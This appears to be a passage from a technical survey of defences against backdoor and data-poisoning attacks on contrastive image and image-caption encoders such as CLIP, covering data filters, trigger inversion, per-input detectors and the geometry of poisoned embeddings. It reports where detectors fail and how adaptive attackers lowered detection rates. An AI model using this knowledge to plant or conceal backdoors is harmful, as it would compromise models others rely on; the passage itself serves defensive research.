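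Their own filter, TraceGuard, compares each pair with other pairs in the dataset. For example, it finds the ten images most similar to each image and checks whether their captions resemble its caption. A cat image with a caption about basketball would fail this test, because most similar images have captions about cats. TraceGuard also looks for phrases that recur across unrelated images, and for captions that fit similar pairs better once a phrase is deleted. It ranks the pairs on six such measures and removes those near the top of several rankings. The rankings also determine how many pairs it removes.

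On average, TraceGuard caught 98.4% of the poisoned samples and removed 5.4% of the clean data. After training on the filtered data, the success measure was at most 1% for 13 of the 19 attacks. One of those 13, CorruptEncoder, succeeded only 0.02% of the time without a defence, so its result is not evidence for or against the filter.

TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack worked as well as before. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the detected poison left the attack with a 79% success rate, while removing all of it left 1.6%. TraceGuard missed the poison from BadCLIP++ at every poisoning rate tested below 5%, and rates in web data are likely to be far lower. In one case, an attacker who knew how TraceGuard worked could reduce its detection rate to 13%.

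The same comparison includes a baseline called "Detect-CLIP", which appears to be the local-outlier method of Huang and colleagues. It caught only 4.8% of the patch poison while removing 5% of the clean data, which is no better than chance. In the original tests, the method had an AUC of 99.9%. The difference may be that the original method uses a model trained on the poisoned data, whereas Li, Xiao and colleagues filter before any such training, when the model has no backdoor that would separate the poisoned images from the others.

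### Filtering pictures without captions

Image-only contrastive learning has no captions to check, so its filters rely on the trigger's effect on the encoder. PatchSearch, from *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, looks for a small patch that can change how the encoder groups images.

One detection method trains an encoder on the untrusted data and sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. For a given picture, it finds the small region that contributes most to the choice of cluster. It pastes that region onto 1,000 other pictures and counts how many move to the original picture's cluster. A trigger should move many more pictures than an ordinary region would.

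Testing every picture this way would be slow, so PatchSearch tests two per cluster, drops the quarter of the clusters that look least suspicious, and repeats. It tests about 6% of the pictures in total. It then trains a small classifier to recognise the 20 most suspicious patches and removes every picture in which the classifier finds one.

In ImageNet-100 poisoned with SSL-Backdoor, PatchSearch found 98% to 99% of the poisoned images. Between 48% and 60% of the images it removed were poisoned, a high share given that the poisoning rate was at most 1%. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 0.7% with BYOL and from 35% to 0.8% with a larger ViT-B encoder trained by MoCo v3. The search took 1.5 hours on four GPUs, compared with about 16 hours to train the larger encoder.

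PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the trigger well. With a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2, the attack succeeded only 14% of the time, and barely half of the 20 most suspicious pictures were poisoned. Filtering the data with the larger encoder reduced the attack success rate on the ResNet-18 to 0.8%. The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, so it is unsuited to patterns like CTRL's that cover the whole picture.

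Li and colleagues tried to filter out CTRL's triggered pictures by how tightly their embeddings are packed, removing the densest clusters. Huang and colleagues instead look for isolated points, partly because they compare each image with only a small random sample. Li and colleagues tested their filter with a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10, where the attack had succeeded 98% of the time without a defence.

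The filter caught 96.6% of the poison with DBSCAN, a fast clustering method, but wrongly flagged 10.2% of the clean pictures. After retraining, the attack succeeded 13% of the time. A stricter setting reduced the false alarms to 0.4% but missed about 100 of the 500 poisoned pictures, and the attack then succeeded 44% of the time. When the poisoning rate was 5%, the stricter setting caught 97.8% of the poison but missed about 55 pictures, which were enough for the attack to succeed 60% of the time. OPTICS, a slower method, caught 99.6% of the poison at the 1% rate without any false alarms, but it took 1.5 hours instead of about ten seconds on a dataset of only 50,000 small pictures.

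*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines density with a second test and filters during training. After each pass through the data, it selects the embeddings with the smallest k-distances. Some of these belong to clean pictures that resemble one another, so DIFT compares each candidate with ten trusted pictures from every class. A clean picture should be close to the trusted pictures of at least one class, so only candidates that are far from all of them remain suspects. DIFT repeats this until the list of suspects stops changing, then adds other pictures with similar embeddings.

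This second test would fail if the poisoned pictures were thoroughly mixed with the target class, as Li and colleagues found. But in an example with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the poisoned candidates were clearly farther from the trusted pictures than the clean candidates were.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a proof that poisoned pictures cluster tightly. The proof assumes that adding the trigger brings the embeddings of any two pictures closer together, which is essentially its conclusion, so the experiments are better evidence of the clustering.

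Once DIFT has found the poisoned pictures, it briefly trains the encoder to push their embeddings apart, then finishes ordinary training without them. Zhu and colleagues tested it against CTRL at a poisoning rate of 1%, with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL. They also tested the filter from Li and colleagues, followed by retraining, and the DBSCAN column shows those results.

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | After DBSCAN and retraining | After DIFT | Loss of clean accuracy with DIFT |
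|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98–99% | 47–52% | 1.5–2.5% | 0.1–2.0 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 96% | 63–75% | 0–0.7% | 0.7–1.3 points |
| ImageNet-100 | 49–67% | 37–49% | 3.6–5.3% | 3.3–4.4 points |

Without the step that pushes the poisoned embeddings apart, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, even though DIFT excluded the poisoned samples it found from the rest of training. A filter that acts partway through training therefore has to repair the model as well as clean the data. DIFT also needs trusted, labelled images of every class, which may not exist for a large collection of unlabelled web images.

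### What filtering costs in clean data

Removing clean data often does little harm to average accuracy. When Huang and colleagues removed 10% of Conceptual Captions, they discarded about 230,000 images to remove between 230 and 2,300 poisoned ones. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by −1.0 to +0.5 percentage points. One reason is that many of the discarded images were already useless, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" that still had their original captions.

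The loss was larger in some other tests. For the attack with three triggers and one target, the average accuracy of linear probes on seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. TraceGuard reduced clean performance by 14 percentage points in one fine-tuning experiment.

Researchers disagree about how serious SafeCLIP's drawbacks are. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) argues that it harms performance because it matches images to captions only within the safe set. *BadCLIP++* calls its cost "impractically high". But in *Better Safe than Sorry*, average zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets was 0.9 percentage points higher with SafeCLIP than with ordinary training. Huang and colleagues also measured ImageNet accuracy of about 17% with either method. These models were small and weak, so the results could be different for a model trained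 on hundreds of millions of pairs.

Filters also remove data from clean datasets, so a long list of flagged samples is not evidence of an attack. PatchSearch removed about 6,000 pictures, or 5%, from a clean version of ImageNet-100, more than it removed from the poisoned versions. This may be because its classifier learns from the 20 most suspicious patches even if none of them is a trigger. TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of clean single-source datasets and 20% of a clean dataset that mixed several sources.

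Filtering could also remove most of the examples of a rare subject or group of people from the training data while hardly changing the model's average accuracy. An unusual but genuine picture can look like an outlier, and Li, Xiao and colleagues warn that filters may remove more from some sources than from others.

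## Can a backdoor be found in a finished model?

In tests, detectors have found most of the backdoors that researchers planted in finished models. Many also raise false alarms, and each needs something the defender may not have, such as the model's weights or a second model known to be clean. The defender here has received an encoder from someone else and has never seen its training data, so they cannot filter that data.

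Such a defender can test the model for a backdoor or test individual inputs for a trigger. Testing the model lets the defender reject it before anyone relies on it. Testing inputs helps people who must use the model anyway, or who can only query it through an online service. But input tests are run on every image rather than once per model, so even a low false-alarm rate soon produces many false alarms.

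### Reconstructing the trigger

Most tests of whole models use trigger inversion, a search for a pattern that would work as a trigger. Many of these methods derive from Neural Cleanse, published in 2019 for supervised classifiers. It assumes that a small change can make the model assign any picture to the attacker's target class, while other classes require a larger change.

For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

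$$\operatorname{mean}_x\,\ell\big(h((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\sum_i |m_i|$$

where h is the classifier, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and ℓ is small when the classifier chooses t. The last term penalises large masks, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. It divides the gap between that mask's size and the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that outliers barely affect. If the median size is 100, the median absolute deviation is 15 and one class has a mask of size 40, that class scores 60/22.2, or about 2.7. A score above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

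Li and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse in their 2023 comparison of supervised and contrastive backdoors. It missed both contrastive backdoors, whose scores of 0.72 and 1.09 were too low to be flagged. It also missed one of the two supervised backdoors, which scored 1.47, so contrastive training can't be the only reason for the failures. Another reason is that Neural Cleanse assumes triggers are small, and a faint pattern spread over the whole picture violates that assumption.

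Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for each class, but an encoder without a classifier has no classes to search through. DECREE, from 2023, instead looks for a small pattern that gives many different pictures nearly the same embedding. SSL-Cleanse, from 2024, sorts the embeddings into clusters and searches for a trigger for each cluster.

Chen and colleagues used DECREE as a baseline for *DEFUSE*, their detector of triggered images. DECREE caught 77% of the triggered images for a CLIP model poisoned through captions, but only 0.1% for SSL-Backdoor, BadEncoder and the distribution-preserving attack. The comparison is harsh because DECREE is meant to judge encoders, not individual images.

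### CLIP-Inspector

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies trigger inversion to CLIP models that an outside company has customised by prompt tuning. The company leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts each class's text to suit the image. A dishonest company can train this network to produce misleading text embeddings whenever the trigger is present. The image embeddings barely change, so a test that examines only the image encoder can miss the backdoor.

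CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern δ that makes the model choose a given class c. The pattern may change each pixel's colour values by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search minimises

$$L_c(\delta)=-\operatorname{mean}_x\Big[s_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\ne c}s_k(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where s_c is the similarity between the image and the text for class c. This raises the similarity to class c above that of its closest competitor. Unlike Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector doesn't assume that the trigger covers only a small area.

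It then measures how often each class's pattern works on other images and how low the loss was during the search. It expresses both as standard deviations from the average over classes and combines them so that a high success rate and a low loss raise the score. It then standardises the combined scores and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

In one backdoored model, the pattern for the target class worked 95% of the time, compared with 28% for the best pattern for any other class. In the corresponding clean model, the pattern for the same target class worked 8% of the time.

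The defender needs the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which need not show any of those classes. When Jindal and colleagues used 1,000 images, the triggers they reconstructed for one attack worked 95% of the time on average, compared with 60% when they used only 100.

CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models as clean or backdoored. The test used one clean model and four backdoored ones trained on each of ten datasets. The four attacks used a faint optimised pattern, a blended-in picture, slight warping, and a faint pattern confined to a few pixels. CLIP-Inspector missed two of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of the ten clean ones. Calling every model backdoored would have been right for 40 of the 50.

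The AUC, here the chance that a backdoored model scores above a clean one, is a better guide. It was 97.3% for CLIP-Inspector and 49.5% for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. On one dataset, Neural Cleanse found a pattern that worked over 99% of the time for the target class even in the clean model. The mask sizes, which it could still compare, did not separate the clean models from the backdoored ones.

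Ten clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If the rates in this experiment held for a company checking 1,000 models, ten of which had backdoors, the company would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 99 clean ones.

The threshold of 2 may not suit other models either. If the scores of 50 classes in a clean model followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. Nine of the ten clean models stayed below 2, so their scores evidently didn't follow a bell curve. Jindal and colleagues recommend using a few models known to be clean or backdoored to set the threshold.

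All three mistakes occurred on datasets where the model did not distinguish the classes well, which the researchers identify as a limitation. They also leave open whether the method can detect semantic triggers, such as a particular kind of object. Checking 50 classes took less than an hour on one A100 GPU, so checking the 1,000 classes of ImageNet could take most of a day.

Jindal and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about CLIP-Inspector and makes the backdoor respond only to the exact trigger. This reduced the attack's average success rate from 99% to 64%. They count eight of the ten backdoors as detected, rejecting one high score because the reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time. By that rule they should also have rejected a second high score, leaving seven detected backdoors.

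The evidence on backdoors in the encoder itself is limited to three models with blended-in triggers. CLIP-Inspector identified all three without any changes, although its reconstructed trigger worked only 62% of the time for one of them.

A reconstructed trigger can also help repair the model. Jindal and colleagues trained the prompt-tuned models to classify images correctly even with the reconstructed trigger added. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 6%, but only to 47% when they used a pattern reconstructed for the wrong class. The search had therefore usually found a pattern that acted much like the real trigger.

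### Text encoders and backdoors that nobody planted

A trigger in text is harder to reconstruct because words can't change by small amounts the way pixels can. With a vocabulary of V tokens, which are words or parts of words, there are V^k possible triggers of length k. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by searching for a vector that the encoder can process in place of a token. The vector can change gradually and doesn't have to match any real word.

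Wang and colleagues' method, AMDET, relies on a side effect of backdoors in text encoders. An encoder produces a vector for every token in a text, and each vector depends partly on other tokens. When a text contains the trigger, many of a backdoored encoder's vectors depend heavily on it, so they become alike. They found that the average cosine similarity between these vectors was typically around 0.8 in texts with the trigger, much higher than in ordinary texts.

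AMDET inserts its trial vector near the start of 4,000 ordinary texts and adjusts it so that the vectors within each text become similar, the text's overall embedding changes, and that embedding differs from the one an older, trusted model produces. AMDET needs the weights of the suspect model and a related model that is assumed to be clean, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. In one test, AMDET found none of the backdoors without the comparison to the trusted model.

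The search also found suitable vectors in clean models, including the official CLIP text encoder. When Wang and colleagues inserted such a vector into different texts and gave them to an image generator, it produced nearly the same picture each time. They call this a "natural backdoor feature". An attacker may not be able to exploit it by typing, since the vector may not correspond to any word.

To exclude these cases, AMDET varies the vector slightly and measures how the loss changes. In backdoored models, the loss tends to form a smooth bowl around the vector, while in clean models its shape is more irregular. AMDET requires at least 80% of the curvature values it measures to be positive, as they would be near the bottom of a bowl.

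Wang and colleagues tested 1,800 backdoored models and 1,800 models fine-tuned on clean data. The table shows the results for CLIP, LongCLIP, which handles longer texts, and SigLIP, which uses a different contrastive loss. The trigger imitated the embedding of a target text in half of the attacks and the embedding of a target image in the other half. Precision is the share of flagged models that had a backdoor. The last column can be calculated from the other two if each row covers equal numbers of backdoored and clean models.

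| Text encoder and target | Backdoored models caught | Precision | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 91.7% | 87.3% | about 13% |
| CLIP, image | 90.7% | 87.7% | about 13% |
| LongCLIP, text | 98.0% | 88.3% | about 13% |
| LongCLIP, image | 94.7% | 87.9% | about 13% |
| SigLIP, text | 79.7% | 100% | 0% |
| SigLIP, image | 78.7% | 100% | 0% |

The false-alarm rate for CLIP may be higher than the table suggests. In a smaller set of tests with apparently the same thresholds, precision was only 76%. If those tests used equal numbers of backdoored and clean models, AMDET wrongly flagged about 31% of the clean ones.

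AMDET covers only fixed triggers that send every text to the same target. The attackers it considers alter the training loss instead of just poisoning data, which is a realistic threat for models released by strangers. When an attacker trained the model to keep the token vectors dissimilar, AMDET still detected 96% to 97% of the backdoors. It took five to six minutes per model on average.

### Checking one input at a time

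STRIP, an early input test for supervised classifiers, blends a suspect picture with several clean ones and checks how much the predictions vary. An ordinary picture should get different predictions in different blends. A triggered picture may keep going to the attacker's target, because the trigger overrides everything else. STRIP measures the variation by the average entropy of the predicted probabilities:

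$$H=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_k p_{jk}\log p_{jk}$$

where p_jk is the probability of class k in blend j, out of n blends. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger. If a classifier gives one class a probability of 0.99 in every blend, the entropy is close to zero.

Li and colleagues found that STRIP failed on contrastive backdoors. A likely reason is that the embedding of a triggered picture still reflects some of the picture's content. When STRIP blends in another picture, it changes that content and weakens a faint trigger, so the prediction may change roughly as it would for a clean picture.

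### Comparing the encoder with others

*The Platonic Defense* checks whether a suspect encoder agrees with trusted encoders about an image. Chen and colleagues used DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders. They trained a separate network to score whether a set of embeddings belongs together, using matching sets from a single clean image and mismatched sets in which at least one embedding came from a different image.

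The defender needs the suspect encoder's embeddings, but not its weights, its training data, or examples of triggered images. The defender also needs clean images to train the scoring network and has to run the trusted encoders on every image.

Chen and colleagues tested two attacks on CLIP and seven on an image-only encoder, including SSL-Backdoor, CTRL, CorruptEncoder and BadEncoder. The average AUC was 95% on CLIP and 94% on the image-only encoder. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, which depends on where the defender sets the threshold.

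A second version of the network corrects the suspect embedding instead of just scoring it. Chen and colleagues trained it to remove random noise from clean embeddings, using the trusted embeddings as a guide. Across the seven image-only attacks, the correction reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence.

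Some of this accuracy may come from the trusted encoders, which are themselves strong models. A defender who has them could instead replace the suspect encoder with one of them. The defence is most useful when the suspect encoder has some other advantage, or when existing systems depend on its embeddings.

An attacker who can also backdoor the trusted encoders can get past the defence. When Chen and colleagues tested this with four trusted encoders, the attack succeeded 26% of the time if only SigLIP2 was backdoored, 70% if SigLIP2 and DINOv2 both were, and 100% if all four were. Backdooring any one of the other three alone had no such effect. Adding more encoders therefore gives limited protection if the correction depends heavily on one of them.

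The experiments mainly covered images, and Chen and colleagues expect comparisons with text or audio encoders to need more training data. They did test a version that compares images with generated captions, and it remained effective.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

*DEFUSE*, by some of the same researchers, tests whether an embedding still describes the image it came from. An image generator rebuilds a picture from the embedding alone, and DINOv2 then measures how similar its content is to that of the original image. If a triggered photograph of a dog has an embedding close to "banana", the generator may produce a banana, and the mismatch reveals the trigger.

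Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator, to accept the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of text. They compare the content of the rebuilt and original images instead of their pixels, because an embedding omits much of the detail in an image. A rebuilt picture of a dog can be correct even if the dog is facing the other way.

An earlier detector, DeDe, rebuilds a picture from its embedding and visible parts of the original. Its generator can copy from those parts instead of using a misleading embedding. In one test with a small trigger, DeDe's AUC fell to 82%, although the attack still worked 96% of the time. DEFUSE avoids this problem by giving its generator no part of the original picture.

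DEFUSE works without the suspect encoder's weights or any information about the attack, but it needs a collection of images to train the generator, which must run for every image checked. The table shows DEFUSE's results against seven attacks. Detectors that performed no better than chance had a precision of about 50%, which suggests that about half of the test images carried triggers. The last column is an estimate based on that proportion.

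| Attack | Triggered images caught | Precision | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 85.2% | 81.0% | about 20% |
| CTRL | 75.5% | 77.0% | about 23% |
| Bi-level trigger optimisation | 86.8% | 81.4% | about 20% |
| Caption poisoning of CLIP | 98.0% | 92.3% | about 8% |
| BadEncoder | 93.4% | 84.3% | about 17% |
| Distribution-preserving attack | 80.2% | 84.7% | about 14% |
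| BadCLIP | 92.2% | 83.2% | about 19% |

False alarms at these rates would make DEFUSE hard to use on ordinary traffic. If one image in 100 carried an SSL-Backdoor trigger, only about 4% of the flagged images would contain one. Among clean images, similarity after rebuilding tended to be lowest for crowded scenes, ambiguous subjects and pictures containing text, so these would probably cause many of the false alarms.

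Chen and colleagues measured DEFUSE's false alarms on medical and aerial images, using a generator trained on ImageNet. DEFUSE caught 87% of triggered chest X-rays and wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones. It caught 80% and wrongly flagged 2% on one set of aerial images, and caught 89% and wrongly flagged 10% on another. On pictures of skin lesions, it caught 97% and wrongly flagged 8%.

DEFUSE can also filter a dataset. When 1% of the images were poisoned and it could flag at most 10% of all images, it caught 44% of the poison from SSL-Backdoor and 93% from caption poisoning. Training a second classifier using the flagged images and 10,000 clean ones raised both figures to nearly 100%. A defender who has only one suspect image can't take this step.

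The detector is vulnerable to altered images. When an attacker added faint noise that made the original and rebuilt pictures seem more alike, the AUC fell to 78%. Adding random noise to the images before checking them restored it to 90%. This test used only 50 images. By contrast, poisoning about 3% of the generator's training data had little effect on detection.

### Finding and removing the trigger region

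A defender can look for the part of an image that controls its embedding instead of judging the whole image. CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), covers one square of the image at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Covering a square that contains the trigger should move the embedding further than covering most others.

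CLIPGuard then uses a segmentation model, which outlines separate objects and regions, to find the exact shapes in the most sensitive squares. It removes each shape in turn, fills the gap with plausible background and computes

$$\text{score}=a\,\lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert+b\,\operatorname{mean}_t\big[s(x,t)-s(x',t)\big]$$

where x′ is the image with the shape removed, t runs over the texts that best matched the original image, and a and b are weights. A high score means that removing the shape changed the embedding a lot and made the image match those texts less well. CLIPGuard fills in any shape that scores above a threshold and gives the repaired image to the model.

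CLIPGuard needs only embeddings and similarities, not weights or training data. But an ordinary object can control an image's embedding as a trigger can, since removing the dog from a photograph of a dog changes the photograph's meaning. CLIPGuard may therefore damage clean images, and at least one of its thresholds has to suit the dataset.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on data with a 10% poisoning rate and tested the defense CLIPGuard on two ten-class sets of everyday pictures, STL-10 and Imagenette. Against four older types of attack, including patches and blended-in pictures, CLIPGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 98.4% to 3.2% on STL-10 and from 98.1% to 4.2% on Imagenette. Clean accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on STL-10 and 3.6 on Imagenette. Against three newer attacks, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate from about 97% to between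 3% and 4% on both datasets.

SCAM, one of the newer attacks, writes misleading words on the image. It also works on clean models, so stopping it doesn't show that a defense has found a backdoor.

The study does not report how many triggers CLIPGuard found or how many clean images it altered. The fall in clean accuracy measures false alarms only indirectly, because a model can still classify an altered image correctly. A low attack success rate also does not show that the model classified the repaired images correctly, since it could have assigned them to a wrong class other than the attacker's target.

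The Imagenette results are also hard to interpret because clean accuracy was only about 58% before the defence. This is surprisingly low for a CLIP model choosing between ten easily distinguished classes, and may mean the fine-tuning had damaged the encoder.

The size of the squares affects both speed and protection. With an 8 by 8 grid, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on Imagenette. A coarser 4 by 4 grid was almost twice as fast, but the attack succeeded 11% of the time in a test on Imagenette, compared with 3% for the finer grid.

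*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) compares a poisoned CLIP model's output with what a segmentation model finds in the same images, and treats disagreements as clues to the trigger and the affected classes. It then uses them to select a small dataset for repairing the model by fine-tuning. Unlike CLIPGuard, this method requires access to the model's weights.

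## Why does the geometry of the embeddings affect detection?

A detector works only if poisoned samples occupy the kind of position in the embedding space that it is designed to find. Li and colleagues found poisoned images mixed in with the target class, where filters built for supervised learning missed most of them. Huang and colleagues found poisoned images separated from the samples around them, where simple outlier scores detected them. The two studies used different poison and compared each sample with different neighbours, so their findings need not conflict.

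The table sets the outlier tests beside the density filter that Li and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

| | Li and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures only | Pictures with captions |
| What the poisoned pictures show | The target class | Mostly unrelated things, with a false caption |
| Poisoning rate | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Comparison set | All 50,000 training pictures | A random batch of 2,048 pairs |
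| Poisoned pictures in that set | About 500 | About 0.2 to 2 |
| Neighbourhood size | 30 or 100 | 16 |
| What gives the poison away | Unusually crowded surroundings | Unusually empty surroundings |

### Detectors that expect a separate cluster

Activation clustering, SCAn and similar filters rely on the assumption that, in a backdoored model, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form two clusters, while each of the other classes forms only one. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this assumption latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

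Qi and colleagues tested whether clean and poisoned pictures form separate clusters in the embeddings of supervised classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned pictures. For six existing attacks, the two clusters were clearly visible. The silhouette score, which rises as two groups move apart relative to their own spread, was between 0.26 and 0.47. SPECTRE, a filter based on robust statistics, caught at least 96% of the poison from each attack.

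They then designed two attacks to reduce the separation by tampering only with the training data. The silhouette scores fell to about 0.1, and SPECTRE caught at most 7% of the poisoned samples. Supervised backdoors therefore often produce latent separability as a side effect, but a backdoor can work without it.

Poisoned and clean samples can still differ when they are only weakly separated. Qi and colleagues could see a difference when they used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to draw the best boundary. Detection can also fail when there is a visible cluster. Activation clustering caught none of the poison from two of the six older attacks.

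Supervised training only requires the model to assign triggered pictures to the target class, so the model can embed them in a separate region from the class's clean pictures. A contrastive loss acts directly on the positions of the embeddings, so the content that poisoned pictures share with the target class can keep them close to it.

Two further tests by Li and colleagues fit this explanation. The first used fine-pruning, which removes the neurons that respond least to clean data, on the assumption that the backdoor uses different neurons from the main task. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated a supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. With a contrastive backdoor, attack success and clean accuracy fell together, and stopping the attack required removing almost all the neurons. In the second test, the model classified poisoned pictures with about the same confidence as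 clean pictures of the target class, so removing low-confidence samples would not isolate the poisoned ones.

The shared content probably also slows the fall in loss that anti-backdoor learning relies on.

### Detectors that expect an empty neighbourhood

An outlier score depends on what else is in the comparison set. A batch of 1,024 samples contains on average about 0.1 poisoned samples at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 10 at 1% and 102 at 10%. If a batch contains one poisoned sample at the lowest rate, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is 0.9999 to the power of 1,023, or about 0.90. Huang and colleagues use this calculation to explain why the poisoned sample looks isolated. Its nearest neighbours are almost certainly clean, and they are far away.

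SLOF compares a point's k-distance with those of its neighbours, so its scores depend on how the embeddings are spaced. Suppose a batch contains only one poisoned image, which has a k-distance of 0.6, and each of its clean neighbours has a k-distance of 0.3. The ratio of its k-distance to each neighbour's is 0.6/0.3, so its score is 2. A clean image among other clean images has a score of 0.3/0.3, or 1.

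Now suppose the batch contains many poisoned images, packed so closely that each has a k-distance of 0.1. Each poisoned image's neighbours are then also poisoned, and its score is 0.1/0.1, or 1, the same as a clean image's, so SLOF no longer detects it. But its k-distance is a third of a clean image's, so a filter that looks for crowded regions would detect it.

The same poisoned images can therefore look isolated in a small sample and crowded in the full dataset, which would explain why opposite methods both work. Li and colleagues searched for dense clusters among all the training images, about 500 of which were poisoned. DIFT, the filter from Zhu and colleagues, likewise starts with the images with the smallest k-distances.

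It also suggests that small batches, which Huang and colleagues say they use to save time, may improve detection. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, their full dataset contains about 230 poisoned images. If these are close together, a poisoned image's neighbourhood of 16 could consist entirely of other poisoned images. Comparing every image with the whole dataset might then make detection worse as well as slower, though this is an inference that their experiments don't test.

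### Where the simple explanation falls short

In the invented example, SLOF fails once poisoned images fill the neighbourhood. With batches of 2,048 and 16 neighbours, that should start at a poisoning rate of about 1%. Huang and colleagues measured the AUC at several rates for the patch trigger, and SLOF did not fail until the rate reached 10%.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch | k-distance AUC | SLOF AUC | Local dimensionality AUC |
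|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% | 69.8% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 102 | 100% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 205 | 95.4% | 63.0% | 1.2% |
| 10%, with 256 neighbours | 205 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |

The bottom row shows why detection holds up to a poisoning rate of 10%, as Huang and colleagues report. A batch at that rate contains about 205 poisoned images, too few to fill the larger neighbourhood of 256. That neighbourhood must also include clean images, so the poisoned ones stand out again.

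The result at 10% with 16 neighbours also partly fits the example. SLOF did badly, as expected when an image's neighbours have surroundings about as crowded as its own. But the plain k-distance still had an AUC of 95.4%, so the poisoned images usually had emptier surroundings than clean ones, whereas in the example their surroundings were more crowded.

In the last column, for local intrinsic dimensionality, the AUC was close to zero at rates of 1% and above, so poisoned images almost always had lower values than clean ones. The estimate is low when some of the 16 neighbours are much closer than the sixteenth. Poisoned images may therefore form many small, tight groups, with too few members in each batch to make up all 16 neighbours. That would fit the results at 1% and 5%, but it is only an inference from the scores. The captions in each batch also count as possible neighbours, and the test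 doesn't separate their effect from that of the images.

These measurements also show that the poisoning rate alone can't explain why the two studies differ. At a 1% rate, poisoned images had unusually large k-distances in the CLIP-style model, whereas DIFT found poisoned images by their small k-distances in image-only encoders. The studies also used different comparison sets and different poison. Entanglement is also separate from crowding. The entanglement ratio uses a pool with equal numbers from every group, so on CIFAR-10 about 9% of the pool is poisoned regardless of the poisoning rate in training.

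A controlled test would change one of these conditions at a time. It could compute the same outlier scores on an image-only encoder with different batch sizes, or measure the entanglement ratio in a CLIP-style model with clean-label poison. The sampling effect follows from the formulas and is a plausible explanation, but nobody has yet shown how much of the difference it accounts for.

### Captions, encoders and triggers

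Huang and colleagues found clean-label poison the hardest kind to detect with outlier scores, but one such score, SLOF, still reached an AUC of 97% on it with ResNet-50. Matching a poisoned image's content to its label therefore seems to make the image less isolated among the embeddings, but does not necessarily hide it.

In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for filters that compare images with captions. With a ResNet-50 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%, image-caption similarity detected seven of nine attacks with an AUC of at least 99%, but its AUC was only 79% for a clean-label attack. The outlier score DAO also did worst on the clean-label attack, with an AUC of 83%.

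The study reports an average AUC of 93% for DAO, well below the original results, but its numbers need checking. For the patch trigger, it reports that DAO could catch every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06% of clean pairs. That would require an AUC of at least 97.9%, but the study reports 95.3%. Some of its figures for two other detectors are also identical to those Huang and colleagues published for lower poisoning rates.

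CASCADE, the detector that the study introduces, relies on the geometry of the captions. Attackers in these experiments write captions from templates, so the poisoned captions have similar embeddings. CASCADE first predicts from each image what its caption's embedding should be and looks for pairs that don't fit. It takes the 100 worst pairs as examples of poison, then compares the remaining uncertain captions with theirs. For each caption, it computes

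$$p=\frac{1+n}{1+q}$$

where q is the number of example captions and n is how many of them are at least as far from the other examples, on average, as the new caption is. CASCADE treats the pair as clean if p is small. With 100 examples and a threshold of 0.05, it accepts a pair only if n is 4 or less.

In theory, this second step wrongly accepts at most 5% of the poisoned pairs it examines. The guarantee requires the examples to be a random sample of the poisoned pairs, but CASCADE selects the most suspicious ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first step accepted as clean. In the experiments, CASCADE had an average AUC of 98.7%, which fell to between 93.9% and 95.8% against attackers who knew how it worked.

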